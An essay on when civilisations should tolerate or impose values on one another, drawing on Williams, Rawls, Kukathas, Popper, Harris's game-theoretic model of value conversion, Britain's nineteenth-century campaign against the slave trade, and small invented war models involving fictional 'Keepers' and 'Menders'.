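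Someone who gives up the third claim can be a relativist without contradiction. The philosopher David Velleman, in LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, considers the Kikuyu, who see nothing wrong with female circumcision, and the Mbuti, who think it wrong. If morality is local, both views may be true, since each is about that people's own morality. The two peoples still disagree about how to treat young women. Relativism may stop the Mbuti from saying that the Kikuyu are mistaken, but it gives neither people a reason to stay out of the other's affairs.

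A decision to stay out can involve a moral judgement. Midgley (2005) points out in *What, if Anything, is Moral Relativism?* that people who say it doesn't matter what another society does with its dead have already judged that the practice isn't wrong. They leave it alone because they think it isn't bad enough to be their business.

Williams uses the example of the Spaniards who came upon the Aztec temples with Cortés. One of them described their horror at the sight of human sacrifice. Williams finds it absurd to dismiss this horror as narrow-minded, because it showed that they saw the victims as human beings. He answers the objection that they had no right to be in Mexico by asking whether a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody must keep out of it because he is trespassing.

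He admits that many societies have interfered when they should not have, often more brutally than the people they were trying to stop. His objection shows that anyone who wants a general rule against interference must defend it as a moral principle, and cannot derive it from the claim that no universal principles exist. This leaves open whether interference is ever justified.

### If a norm applies to everyone

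One argument against tolerance is that cruelty to children is wrong everywhere, and since this civilisation knows that and has the power to stop the cruelty, it must. The LessWrong reader who wondered why anyone would want to live and let live came close to making this argument.

If a practice is wrong, it doesn't follow that whoever notices has a right to use force against it, let alone that the reasons for using force outweigh those against. Williams quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who separates the values people may use to run their own lives from those they may use to justify political power. Someone can believe that sex outside marriage is a sin for everybody and still think that the police should have nothing to do with it.

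Williams finds two ways of understanding this restraint. In the first, people's morality is up to them, and nobody should force them or perhaps even persuade them to change it. In the second, which is political, people may argue with those they disapprove of, warn their children against them and refuse to see them socially, but the state must not use its power against them. Williams prefers the second. If tolerant people could show disapproval only through calm argument, it would be hard to believe that they strongly disapproved.

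The political version also suits civilisations better, since it lets the Menders broadcast their case against pain as much as they like. But it began as a view about what a state may do to its own citizens. Williams holds that anyone who claims political authority must be able to tell each person they constrain why they may do so. Otherwise they are treating that person simply as an enemy. A civilisation that sends an army to reform another would have to explain what gives it authority over people who were never its citizens.

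Early Christian writers tried to supply the missing premise by arguing that only willing faith pleases God, so forcing anyone to believe is pointless. Augustine at first agreed. Later, when a rival movement called the Donatists threatened to split the Church, he decided that force could be a duty if nothing else would save a person's soul. He pointed to people who had returned to the Catholic Church under pressure and then come to believe sincerely. So the claim that force cannot change minds is factual and can be false. It would be a poor defence against a species like the Superhappies, who could alter minds directly.

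Pierre Bayle, a French philosopher, answered Augustine in the 1680s with an argument that would hold even if force worked. He thought any sincere person, religious or not, could recognise a duty of mutual respect by reason alone, and that religious truth, which rested on faith, could not override that duty. If certainty entitles the Menders to convert the Keepers by force, it also entitles the Keepers, who are just as certain, to convert the Menders by force.

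Forst, building on Bayle, argues that rules backed by force need reasons that those subject to them could accept as free and equal persons, and that a contested idea of the good life is not such a reason. He acknowledges that one may question whether this test is impartial. A Mender might say that the badness of pain is not an article of faith, since anyone who has burnt a hand knows about it. A Keeper would reply that this proves only that pain hurts. They would then have to settle which reasons both sides ought to accept, which might be as hard as settling the original dispute. Still, it is consistent to believe that a norm binds everyone and to refuse to enforce it.

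### When the victims are inside

Respecting the Keepers' choice to feel pain is easier if all the Keepers have made that choice. Midgley argues that every society contains dissent, so its members are not all happy to live the same way. Some practices also affect people who never had a choice, such as children, so outsiders who do not interfere may be respecting only the wishes of a civilisation's rulers.

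What tolerance requires depends partly on whether the right to be left alone belongs to groups or to individuals. If it belongs to the group, outsiders owe tolerance to the civilisation as a whole, and members it mistreats have no claim on their help. If it belongs to individuals, the civilisation deserves protection only as far as its members want to live its way. An adult Keeper could then insist on keeping her own pain, but the right would not let her impose pain on a daughter who wanted to be rid of it.

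A right of individuals doesn't automatically license an invasion, because a war might kill more children than it saved or leave the survivors worse off. But it does mean that outsiders cannot refuse to act merely by saying that the matter is internal. A right of groups has a further weakness. *Gender and Justice* warns that the more control a group with nonliberal customs has over its own arrangements, the more likely it is to violate its members' rights. Its example is the system of personal law that Orthodox Jews maintain in Israel, which prevents many women, but not men, from obtaining a divorce.

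### Rawls on decent peoples

The American philosopher John Rawls looked for a position between these two. In *The Law of Peoples*, he asked how liberal peoples should treat peoples who are not liberal but still *decent*. Shang and Wu explain that decent peoples may deny their members free expression, democratic participation and equality between the sexes or between religions, for example by reserving high office for followers of one religion. Rawls argued that liberal peoples should still tolerate them, which means imposing no military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make them change and treating them as equal members of international society in good standing.

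*The Law of Peoples* (Rawls 1993), the essay from which the book grew, argues for protecting a people's sovereignty only if that people honours a limited set of human rights. A people therefore has this standing, and a right to its own ways, only if it meets that minimum for individuals. If eaten children count as persons with a right to life, the Babyeaters fall below the minimum. The Keepers probably do not, even if some of their children would rather not feel pain.

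Rawls defends the arrangement with a thought experiment called the *original position*, in which representatives choose principles without knowing facts that would let them favour their own side. He uses it twice at the international level, first for representatives of liberal peoples, who agree on principles among themselves, and then for representatives of decent peoples, who agree to the same ones.

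Many of Rawls's critics object that the parties represent peoples rather than individuals. The representative of a people that keeps women out of office can accept rules that protect that people's independence. Someone who represented an individual, without knowing that individual's sex, would have good reason to ask for more. The philosopher Allen Buchanan charges that Rawls's approach neglects individual dissenters and minorities. Others, including Simon Caney, argue that it approves the oppressive use of state power. Rawls himself thinks that reasonable people will disagree about religion and the good life. A decent people will therefore have reasonable dissenters, and its government will use force to hold them to a doctrine they reject.

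Rawls imagined a decent Muslim people called Kazanistan and thought it was the best one could realistically hope for from some societies. Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, finds this view despairing and criticises Rawls for keeping the list of human rights so short. This is a strong objection to the claim that Kazanistan is just, but a weaker one to the claim that other peoples should refrain from punishing it, because one can demand more rights for its people and still doubt that sanctions would get them.

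### Kukathas and the right to leave

Kukathas would tolerate far more than Rawls would. He compares a liberal society to an archipelago, where the islands are associations that make their own rules. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that the islands don't have to be liberal. The society as a whole is liberal because people may form islands and move between them. Most liberals think freedom to associate and to leave is necessary, but Kukathas, unusually, thinks it is enough.

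In *Theoretical Foundations of Multiculturalism*, Kukathas starts from an individual right and ends up giving groups almost complete freedom. He argues that when people disagree about what is good and right, nobody should use power to enforce the dominant view. In his view, a tolerant society does not expel, assimilate or subsidise its illiberal groups. If it tolerated only groups that respected certain liberal values, it would be asking everyone to conform to the morality of whoever was in charge.

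In the Multiculturalism Bites interview *Chandran Kukathas on Varieties of Multiculturalism*, Kukathas calls female genital mutilation a terrible practice but says that his position implies tolerating it. He thinks that tolerating only what is tolerable abandons the principle of tolerance. He would rely on persuasion, and doubts that bans help. He describes a Seattle hospital that offered to make a harmless symbolic cut for parents who wanted the procedure for their daughter. A public outcry stopped the plan, and the parents went back to Somalia. Kukathas leaves the listener to imagine what happened there.

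The case is a good warning about clumsy intervention, but it doesn't show that a girl's parents have a right to cut her. Kukathas does allow for limits. He says the public interest might justify stopping families from raising their children to be pickpockets. It is odd to let society step in to protect strangers from theft but not to protect a child from her parents.

The child also can't use the right to leave that is supposed to protect her, because a small child has no money, knowledge or place to go. Brian Barry, a liberal critic, wants the state to take responsibility for children's education and to stop groups from penalising members who leave. Will Kymlicka would give cultural minorities special rights and resources but make them respect their members' basic civil rights. Both would make leaving a more realistic option by interfering more in groups, which is what Kukathas wants to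 avoid.

He admits that no actual regime could be as tolerant as his theory asks, because no government is morally neutral. The theory describes a world with no political regime at all, which he calls "anarcho-multiculturalism" and says is definitely not the world we live in. Civilisations around different stars might live in such a world. But leaving would be much harder there, because a dissident may have no way to reach another planet or may be unable to breathe on it. If groups should be tolerated because their members can leave, a civilisation that nobody can leave has the weakest claim to tolerance. Outsiders could make leaving easier without invading, by offering transport and refuge to anyone who wants to go, though this would not help people whose rulers or parents hold them back.

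Whether a practice occurs at home or abroad does little by itself to settle whether liberals should tolerate it. Some liberals would ban genital cutting in their own societies but tolerate it in other cultures. Li, in *Tolerating the Intolerable*, finds a reasonable case for the reverse, in which liberal states oppose the practice abroad but tolerate it at home. Williams doubts that liberals can find neutral ground on such questions. When a group treats women as inferior but has no wish to impose its beliefs on others, he thinks liberals simply disagree with it, and must weigh the group's point of view and the drawbacks of coercion.

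### Tolerating the intolerant

In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper described what he called the paradox of tolerance. If a society tolerates everyone, including people who want to destroy tolerance, they may succeed. He concluded that a tolerant society should claim the right to suppress them, but he thought it would be most unwise to suppress intolerant opinions as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He meant the right to be used against people who refuse to argue and answer with fists or pistols. Rawls similarly would restrict an intolerant sect only when the tolerant sincerely and reasonably believed that their own security and free institutions were in danger.

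Popper's argument is about self-defence, so it applies to intolerance towards outsiders. A civilisation that executes its own heretics but never troubles anyone else is no danger to its tolerant neighbours. They may still have a reason to intervene to protect the heretics, but Popper's paradox doesn't strengthen it. Similarly, Rawls's decent peoples may be quite intolerant at home but must have no aggressive aims abroad. A republic might do the opposite, letting its own citizens worship as they please but conquering its neighbours to free theirs.

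Intolerance at home can still be a warning of intolerance abroad, depending on the motive. According to Kukathas, the more militant French Calvinists held that a ruler had to establish the true faith and suppress all heretics and idolaters. People who believe that have little reason to stop at a border. The French Crown, he says, persecuted Protestants mainly because it thought a nation needed one religion to hold together. A ruler with that aim can be merciless to his own subjects without caring what foreigners believe.

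Popper's rule is also easy to abuse, since anyone can call an enemy intolerant. Forst notes that those who apply the label are often one-sided and intolerant themselves. He still distinguishes people who reject the norm of tolerance from people who refuse to tolerate that rejection, and he uses the distinction to answer critics who conclude that all tolerance is a sham. Civilisations could use it only if they could tell which of them had rejected the norm first. The Keepers might arm themselves for fear that the Menders would come to cure them, and the Menders might take the weapons as proof that the Keepers were the intolerant ones.

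## Whether agents want to impose their values

Tolerance takes effort only for an agent that wants to interfere, so it matters where that wish comes from and how much agents will give up to satisfy it.

### Four reasons for wanting to interfere

A Mender who objects to pain wherever it occurs wants less of it on the Keepers' planets. She wouldn't care whether an army, a persuasive book or a chance mutation got rid of it.

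Another Mender may believe that the Keepers are breaking a norm against pain that already binds them, and want them to obey it. The LessWrong participant who saw imposition as a way of getting people to acknowledge a fact had this motive in mind. The lucky mutation would leave this Mender a little dissatisfied, because the Keepers would have stopped feeling pain without admitting that they ought to. She might also want to punish them for past violations, even though this would not reduce pain.

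Concern for victims is more selective. The officers who wanted to rescue the Babyeater children were concerned for the children themselves, and a Mender with the same motive would worry about young Keepers who beg for painless bodies and don't get them. If they could all move to the Menders' worlds, she would have no further complaint, even though willing adults would still feel pain.

Agents without nosy preferences can still interfere out of fear. The Menders may worry that their own children will find the Keepers' poetry about suffering glamorous, or that the Keepers will one day invade and make everybody feel pain again. They would then want to change the Keepers to protect themselves, so a closed border or a reliable peace might work just as well.

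People often have several of these motives at once and may not know which one moves them. An observer can sometimes tell from what satisfies them. If a Mender loses interest in the war as soon as unwilling Keepers have somewhere to go, she was probably motivated by concern for victims.

### Paying to change another player's values

Harris's doctoral thesis in economics, *Preferences and Cooperation* (2018), models the wish to change other people's values as a game. In the chapter "Ideological games", players have ordinary preferences about the outcomes of their dealings with each other, and Harris calls these dealings the "game of life". The players also have *meta-preferences*, which rank combinations of outcomes and the values that everybody ends up with. For instance, a devout woman might prefer a hard life as a believer to an easy one as an unbeliever.

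Before the game of life begins, each player decides whether to pay a cost to influence the other. With two players, the rules are:

- If only one player pays, the other takes on the payer's ordinary preferences.
- If both pay, or neither does, they both keep the preferences they had.

The players know each other's preferences and can foresee how the game of life will go for any combination of values. Harris imagines the payment as the effort of preaching or arguing. But a player who doesn't make this payment cannot hear the arguments and reject them, so the game is closer to imposition than persuasion.

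In Harris's main example, some people follow an ascetic religion and the rest are secular. Devout people prefer to live simply, but the sight of other people's luxuries tempts them, and resisting is unpleasant. A devout person therefore gains when her neighbours convert, even if she doesn't care about their souls. Harris calls this an *instrumental* incentive to convert people. An *ideological* incentive is a direct preference for others to share one's values. The instrumental incentive in this example is like the complaint about bonfire smoke coming through the window, and only the ideological one is nosy. Harris does not distinguish between reasons for having an ideological incentive, so a Mender who hates all pain and a Mender who wants the Keepers to obey a norm could look alike in this game.

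Harris sorts players by how attached they are to their values:

- A *pragmatic* player has no such attachment. She will accept new values if the person she becomes would be better satisfied with how life turns out.
- An *ideological* player would rather keep her values whatever happens. Her worst possible life with them ranks above her best possible life without them.
- A *strongly ideological* player is ideological and also wants others to share her values, and would want this even if she were about to lose them herself. An ideological player who doesn't meet this further condition is *weakly ideological*.

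As an invented example of two strongly ideological players meeting, suppose that either civilisation would lose 10 if it lost its values and gain 4 if it converted the other, and that the payment is 1. The Keepers' result comes first in each cell.

| | Menders pay | Menders don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Keepers pay** | −1, −1 | 3, −10 |
| **Keepers don't pay** | −10, 3 | 0, 0 |

If the Menders spend, the Keepers must spend too or lose their values. If the Menders don't spend, the Keepers gain more from converting them than they spend. So the Keepers spend either way, and the same holds for the Menders. Neither side's values change, and each has wasted 1. Harris proves that this is the only equilibrium for two strongly ideological players when the amount they must spend is small enough. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

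One strongly ideological player is enough to cause the waste, provided the other is at least weakly ideological. The first will spend resources whatever happens, so the second has to spend them too in self-defence.

The result changes if neither civilisation gains anything by converting the other. If neither is trying to convert the other, neither wants to start. Harris calls this outcome "peaceful coexistence", a phrase borrowed from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. But if both are already trying, they can stay stuck in a struggle over values even though neither wants to change the other, because whichever stopped first would lose its own values.

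This happens partly because a single payment both protects one player and threatens the other. Harris mentions in a footnote that one could model attack and defence separately. If the Keepers could protect their own values without endangering the Menders', the Menders would have less reason to start paying.

Civilisations that want to convert each other can also coexist if trying to do so requires a large enough payment. If the payment in the table rises from 1 to 5, the Keepers won't try to convert the Menders, because doing so is still worth only 4 to them. They would, however, pay 5 to avoid losing 10. The same is true of the Menders.

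Harris considers a meeting between a pragmatist and a strongly ideological player whose creed works best, by its own standards, when everyone shares it. If imposing values takes few enough resources, only the ideological player does it. The pragmatist converts, and the two are better off in total than if neither had tried to impose their values, as judged by the meta-preferences they started with. Akon, who lives happily after the Superhappies change him, would count as a pragmatist only if he had not minded beforehand who he was going to become. Many people in the same ending killed themselves rather than change, so they were certainly not pragmatists.

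### Whether meddlers die out or multiply

Harris's main results show what follows if players have such preferences, but not whether such players would be common. That question was part of the LessWrong argument over whether interference was "untenable". One side expected meddlers to fight constantly, and the other expected the meddlers' norms to spread.

Getting into more fights won't make meddling die out unless meddlers lose more by fighting than their victims do. If the Menders attack the Keepers and the war ruins both, civilisations that mind their own business gain no advantage over meddlers, unless a third civilisation stayed out of the war. The argument also assumes that meddlers can't limit their attacks to neighbours too weak to hurt them.

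Meddling spreads only if the converts keep their new values after the army leaves and also come to want to impose them on others. If the Menders cure the Keepers of pain, but the Keepers then take no interest in how anyone else lives, painlessness has spread without adding to the number of meddlers.

In an appendix, Harris works through an example of how these effects might balance. A large population contains two types, *materialists* and *reciprocators*, who meet in random pairs and can recognise each other. The payoffs measure *fitness*, meaning how well each type spreads through cultural rather than genetic evolution. Two reciprocators cooperate and get 3 each. In every other pairing, both players defect and get 0. Reciprocators therefore do better than materialists however many of each there are.

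Harris then makes the materialists ideological. Each of them now pays 5.5 to convert any reciprocator they meet, and the reciprocator loses 1 by being converted. The materialist gets no fitness in return, because the two would have defected anyway. If *r* is the share of reciprocators in the population, the average results are:

- **Materialists:** −5.5*r*
- **Reciprocators:** 3*r* − (1 − *r*)

These are equal when *r* is 2/19, or about 11 per cent. With fewer reciprocators than that, the materialists do better, even though converting people only lowers their own fitness. A rare reciprocator suffers at almost every meeting, because nearly everyone it meets is a materialist, while each materialist hardly ever meets a reciprocator and so hardly ever loses fitness. When the materialists are rare, they lose fitness at almost every meeting and die out.

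The point where the two types do equally well is a threshold. Reciprocators take over if their share is slightly above it and disappear if their share is slightly below it. Harris instead calls this point a steady state and says that ideology lets the materialists keep a stable share of the population. In this example, zeal can protect an established majority against newcomers, but it can't help a small sect of zealots grow.

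Harris also lets the reciprocators become ideological and resist conversion, which lowers their fitness by 5.5. With his numbers, this widens the range of populations in which materialists have the advantage, although he suggests it can narrow it. Reciprocators now need to make up 11/28 of the population, or about 39 per cent, before they do better than the materialists, because being converted would lower their fitness by only 1. Resisting would help their fitness only if conversion lowered it by more than resisting did.

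The outcome in Harris's example depends on which side is more common at the start and how much conversion harms the loser. Harris supposes that converts may later go back to their old values. Zeal would be much more successful if conversion lasted, and this is the most important advantage for the view that imposed norms spread. Selection also needs many competitors and a lot of time, but a region of space might contain only two or three civilisations that ever meet. These arguments don't give a strong reason to expect meddlers to be either common or rare.

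### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's nineteenth-century campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best-documented evidence against the LessWrong prediction that humans would condemn the Babyeaters but do nothing. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) describes the campaign as the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

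Britain had a great deal to lose from abolishing slavery and the slave trade. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported across the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Parliament nevertheless banned the British slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies. Other countries were slow to follow. An average of 525,000 slaves a decade crossed the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, many of them on ships that changed flags when a treaty banned the trade under their old one.

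Britain tried to stop other countries' slave trading by paying them, negotiating with them and threatening them. It wanted treaties that would let its navy search foreign ships and set up courts with judges from both countries to hear the cases. When Portugal refused, Parliament authorised the navy in 1839 to search Portuguese ships without its consent. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and chased slavers inland, and within months Brazil agreed to suppress the trade.

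The slave trade harmed Africans without their consent, as the Babyeaters harmed their children, so it was not purely a domestic practice. But Britain was also trying to change what other countries did at home. Its consul in Havana pressed the Cuban authorities to register slaves so that a court could identify and free those who had been brought in illegally.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the slave trade, most of them from disease off West Africa. They put the economic cost at about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. The ships, diplomats and courts that suppressed the trade cost only 0.05 per cent of national income. The largest losses came from giving up the slave trade and the business of supplying it (0.55 per cent) and from lower exports to the British West Indies (0.54 per cent).

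Most of the cost, then, came from changes Britain made to its own trade and colonies. These losses would have been smaller if other countries had stopped too, and Britain kept accepting them, so they show how much it would sacrifice for the cause. But they are a poor measure of how much it would sacrifice to change foreigners. The direct cost of suppression was a smaller share of income than the 0.23 per cent that rich countries gave on average, between 1975 and 1996, in aid that the recipients did not have to spend on the donor's goods. But suppression also killed thousands of Britain's people and brought the country close to war, which foreign aid rarely does to a donor. Britain had war scares with the United States in 1841 and with Spain in 1853, and its searches of French ships helped to keep relations with France poor for years.

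### Whether morals were a cover for interests

French and American observers suspected that Britain was using its campaign against the slave trade as an excuse to control the seas. Some LessWrong readers similarly attribute religious wars to the pursuit of wealth or power. The suspicion is reasonable, since a government with a selfish aim can nearly always find a moral reason for it. Distinguishing moral motives from selfish ones requires finding situations in which they would lead to different conduct.

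One such situation is when the policy brings no material benefit. Kaufmann and Pape found no noticeable gain to Britain in wealth or power. Its new bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from important sea routes, and trade with Africa in other goods did not grow as some campaigners had promised. British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly 25 per cent in the 35 years after 1807, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

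Britain might still have wanted to hurt those competitors by cutting off their supply of slaves. The West Indian planters supported the campaign against foreign slavers for this reason. But by the late 1830s, when British pressure became heavy, the planters had little influence, and higher sugar prices would have hurt British consumers.

A policy can also lose money because its supporters wrongly expect it to pay. Abolitionist leaders did play down the costs, but their opponents were always eager to advertise them. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners. Voters could hardly have missed this cost, which people expected to raise taxes by 4 per cent for ten years.

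The dispute over sugar in 1841 is better evidence, because the abolitionists' morals conflicted with the support many of them gave to free trade. The governing Whigs, the more reform-minded of the two main parties, proposed to remove the extra duty on foreign sugar. This would have made sugar cheaper, but it would also have meant buying more of it from slave plantations in Cuba and Brazil. Most abolitionists chose to keep the duty, and the government fell after thirty-three Whig members of Parliament withdrew their support. If opposition to slavery had been a cover for economic interest, the abolitionists would have had good reason to drop it then.

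Their victory lasted only five years. Parliament made the sugar duties equal in 1846, and plantations in Cuba and Brazil expanded. By the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, close to the highest level ever. So the British were willing to pay to suppress the slave trade, but not to pay extra for sugar indefinitely.

Votes in Parliament allow another test, because a member's principles and interests may conflict. There were several attempts to end the naval patrols. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that Gwee and Tan studied the votes on these attempts and found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for the patrols. The blogger says they usually look for interests behind political action, so they did not expect this finding.

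In one case, national interest was the cover for a moral aim. In 1806 the British government proposed banning the slave trade to colonies captured from France, arguing that the trade would strengthen an enemy that would probably get the colonies back. Opponents accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of disguising abolition as national interest. He answered that if this were true he would be glad, "not of the disguise, but of the abolition".

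### Why the abolitionists were willing to pay

Disapproval alone did not produce a campaign against slavery. According to Kaufmann and Pape, by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons had long thought slavery immoral because they believed all men had a right to liberty. Yet no significant group demanded action against it before the early 1780s. For decades, then, the British behaved as the LessWrong reader said humans would.

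The people who changed this were mostly Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. The law barred them from universities and many offices, and made them pay tithes to a church they had left. They thought the slave owners, the aristocracy and the established Church belonged to a single system of corruption. They had evidence for this, since colonial governments persecuted Dissenting missionaries who preached to slaves, and the Church of England owned two slave plantations in Barbados.

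Many Dissenters also believed that God punished nations for their sins. In the pamphlet that started the mass campaign in 1783, Quakers asked whether so great an iniquity could go unpunished. Britain had just lost its American colonies, which many took as a sign of God's anger. In 1851 the Unitarian abolitionist Russell Lant Carpenter wrote that "either we must endeavor to reform America, or America will corrupt us".

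All four motives for interference may have been present, but they had different effects. Britons had believed that liberty was every man's right and had known that slaves suffered, but had done little about it. Fear for their own country helped to make abolitionists willing to make sacrifices. This fear was partly self-interested, like the Menders' worry that Keeper poetry would corrupt their children.

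The fear that God would punish Britain for slavery could not have replaced the belief that slavery was wrong, because nobody would have expected the punishment without that belief. The fear also makes it harder to separate moral motives from self-interest. Someone who thinks the nation will be destroyed for its sins has a strong selfish reason to reform it, which a historian who looks only at trade figures will miss.

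Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the abolitionists were not much like cosmopolitans, who hold that everyone belongs to one moral community and should not force their own idea of the good on others. The Dissenters recognised Africans as children of God, but knew little about African cultures and did not respect them. They wanted the people they freed to become pious Christians and docile, productive workers. They were imposing their values on both slave owners and slaves, since they meant to change the owners by law and the slaves by teaching backed by considerable power.

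### A minority can make a civilisation interfere

In Harris's game, a player either wants to convert others or does not, but Britain was divided over slavery. In 1807 about 3.5 per cent of adults belonged to the three largest Dissenting churches, and about thirty members of the House of Commons opposed slavery out of religious conviction. Far more people sympathised with the cause. Around 390,000 people, equal to slightly less than a fifth of the adult male population, signed petitions against the slave trade in 1791 and 1792, but most of them could not vote.

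The small group succeeded because stronger groups needed it. The Tories, the conservative party, wanted to look responsive to the public without giving up any power at home, and abolition threatened that power less than reforming Parliament did. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up an estimated 21 per cent of voters. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the main parties' shares of the vote differed by only 4 to 16 percentage points, so either party could lose power by offending Dissenters.

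Kaufmann and Pape call such an alliance a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The abolitionists, nicknamed the Saints, would not compromise on slavery and disagreed with each other about everything else, so they had nothing to trade. Politicians backed them to win popularity and votes.

Interests therefore mattered a great deal, but to different people from those who cared most about the slaves. A minister might order the navy to Africa to keep his job, because voters wanted it there for religious reasons. Asking whether "Britain" acted from morals or interest assumes that everyone involved had the same motive. The same problem would arise with an alien civilisation. Contact with a friendly majority would reveal little about what the civilisation might do if a few determined reformers held the balance of power.

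Kaufmann and Pape propose this as a general explanation of costly moral action abroad. They think people who believe their own society is already good will want to preserve its strength, while reformers who believe it is corrupt will accept losses to remake it. Costly action abroad would then be most likely as part of a programme of reform at home. They developed this theory from a single case, which they say cannot show how widely it applies. If the theory is right, though, a contented civilisation may be safer to live near than one undergoing moral reform.

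### What happened to the countries Britain pressed

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the slave trade, so an imposed norm can spread. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, the long negotiations over the trade also helped to create a growing international consensus that slavery was a "crime against humanity". The resulting treaties extended from Europe to the Americas, the Arab world and Africa, and were founded on the idea of enforcing a shared norm, by military means if necessary. This is some evidence that imposed values can outlast the force used to impose them.

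But pressure also made some countries more stubborn. French anger at British searches forced Britain to suspend its search agreement with France in 1845. French abolitionists had to distance themselves from British ones, and France freed its slaves during its own revolution in 1848. In Cuba, Britain tried to get slaves registered, but after a slave revolt in 1844 the authorities harshly suppressed free black people and banned searches of plantations for illegal slaves. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, which criticises the myths about the campaign, concludes that liberals should use force sparingly, but accepts that the alternatives are unlikely to be easy either.

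The record does not fully support either side of the selection argument. Britain was strong enough to survive the quarrels it started, and its norm against the slave trade spread, but the practice of sending warships to enforce that norm spread much less. Britain provided almost all of the campaign's naval force, and for decades the other countries that had agreed to end the trade did little to police it.

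### How often people pay to stop what they condemn

Britain's campaign against the slave trade shows that people will sometimes make large sacrifices to change what foreigners do. It doesn't show how often they will, because Kaufmann and Pape chose it as the most expensive case. They think such efforts are extremely rare. The United States did not bomb Auschwitz when it had the chance, and it withdrew from Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers. Nobody, they say, did anything to save Cambodia. Norway, the most generous foreign aid donor, gave an average of 1 per cent of its national product from 1975 to 1996, a little over half the share that the campaign cost Britain each year.

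This supports the prediction of indignation without action, but only for a narrow kind of action. Kaufmann and Pape count a policy as costly moral action only if its supporters justify it on moral grounds and it leaves the country's citizens worse off materially. This is a sensible way to rule out hypocrisy, but it also excludes every case in which a country both wanted to change its neighbours and expected to profit. Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979, but it had been fighting them along its own border, so its invasion would not count. Nor would a holy war whose plunder covered its costs, however sincerely the soldiers believed in it. So imposition could be much more common than costly moral action.

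Imposing values could also be common where it takes few resources. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that researchers should study British and Dutch efforts to end suttee, the burning of widows, which almost certainly took fewer resources than the campaign against the slave trade. A colonial power that already governs a country can ban one of its customs without a war. A civilisation like the Superhappies might find it just as easy to reform a planet. If humans often fail to act because action takes too many resources, we can infer little from their failures about what a far more powerful civilisation would do.

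Britain's own conduct depended on how much the other country could hurt it. In 1841 it claimed a right to board ships flying the American flag to check whether they were really American, but backed down when the United States objected fiercely. In 1850 it burned slave ships in Brazilian harbours. In 1858 it began stopping suspected slavers in Cuban waters, then withdrew when the American reaction raised fears that the United States might seize Cuba. Britain did not think slavery was worse in Brazil, but Brazil could do much less to hurt it than the United States could.

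## When leaving each other alone is stable

Britain burned slave ships in Brazilian harbours but backed down when the United States objected to its searches. Its peace with the Americans over the matter was a *modus vivendi*, a peace that rests on no shared principle and lasts only while neither side expects to gain by breaking it.

Two small models, with invented civilisations and numbers, help illustrate when leaving each other alone is stable. In both, the Keepers cherish pain and the Menders have abolished it.

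### One war, winner takes all

Each civilisation has one territory. It gets *v* from following its own practice at home and suffers *m* for each territory where the other's practice prevails. The two can leave each other alone or fight a single war, which costs each of them *c*. The winner imposes its practice on both territories. If the Menders would win with probability *p*, their choice is between:

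- **Peace:** *v* − *m*. They live painlessly at home and go on minding how the Keepers live.
- **War:** *pv* − 2(1 − *p*)*m* − *c*. If they win, they keep *v* and have nothing left to mind. If they lose, both territories feel pain, including their own.

War pays only if (2*p* − 1)*m* > (1 − *p*)*v* + *c*. With *v* = 10 and *c* = 2, the results are:

| Menders' chance of winning | War pays once *m* exceeds |
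|---|---|
| 0.5 | no value is high enough |
| 0.6 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 2 |

A civilisation never fights at even odds, however much it hates its neighbour's practice. For the Menders, who hate pain, victory would mean one fewer painful territory and defeat would mean one more. At even odds these prospects cancel out, leaving only the risk to their own way of life and the damage from the war, which are both reasons not to fight.

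Good odds have the opposite effect. With a 0.9 chance of winning, the Menders would attack even if they minded the Keepers' practice less than half as much as they valued their own. A much stronger neighbour is therefore dangerous even if it disapproves only mildly.

The calculation also changes if the civilisations differ in size. Suppose the Keepers have *n* territories and the Menders still have one. Peace gives the Menders *v* − *nm* and defeat gives them −(*n* + 1)*m*, so war is better for them if (*p*(*n* + 1) − 1)*m* > (1 − *p*)*v* + *c*. With five Keeper territories and even odds, war is better once *m* exceeds 3.5, because the Menders could reform five territories and would risk only one. Even a one-in-four chance of winning would be enough if *m* were above 19.

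The Keepers, by contrast, would be risking five territories to reform one, so at even odds no amount of hatred would make them attack. In this model, a small civilisation appalled by a vast one is more likely to start a war than a vast one appalled by a small one. But larger civilisations are usually stronger, and if the Menders' chance of winning fell below one in six, war would never be worthwhile for them either.

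All of this assumes that an attacker who loses also loses its own way of life. If a failed attack left the Menders' home untouched, they would attack whenever *pm* exceeded *c*. In the version with one territory each and even odds, they would attack at any *m* above 4. Britain risked ships and sailors off Brazil, but it did not risk Brazil bringing slavery back to Britain. So an even balance of power keeps the peace only if the attacker's own practice is at risk.

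### Meddling round after round

A civilisation can also interfere in smaller ways than conquest. Suppose that in each round either side can convert a share *s* of the other's territory to its own practice, at a cost of *k*. The Menders might release a painkiller that wears off after a year, for example. With *v* = 10, *m* = 10, *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, one round gives these results, with the Keepers' first:

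| | Menders hold back | Menders meddle |
|---|---|---|
| **Keepers hold back** | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |
| **Keepers meddle** | 4, −10 | −6, −6 |

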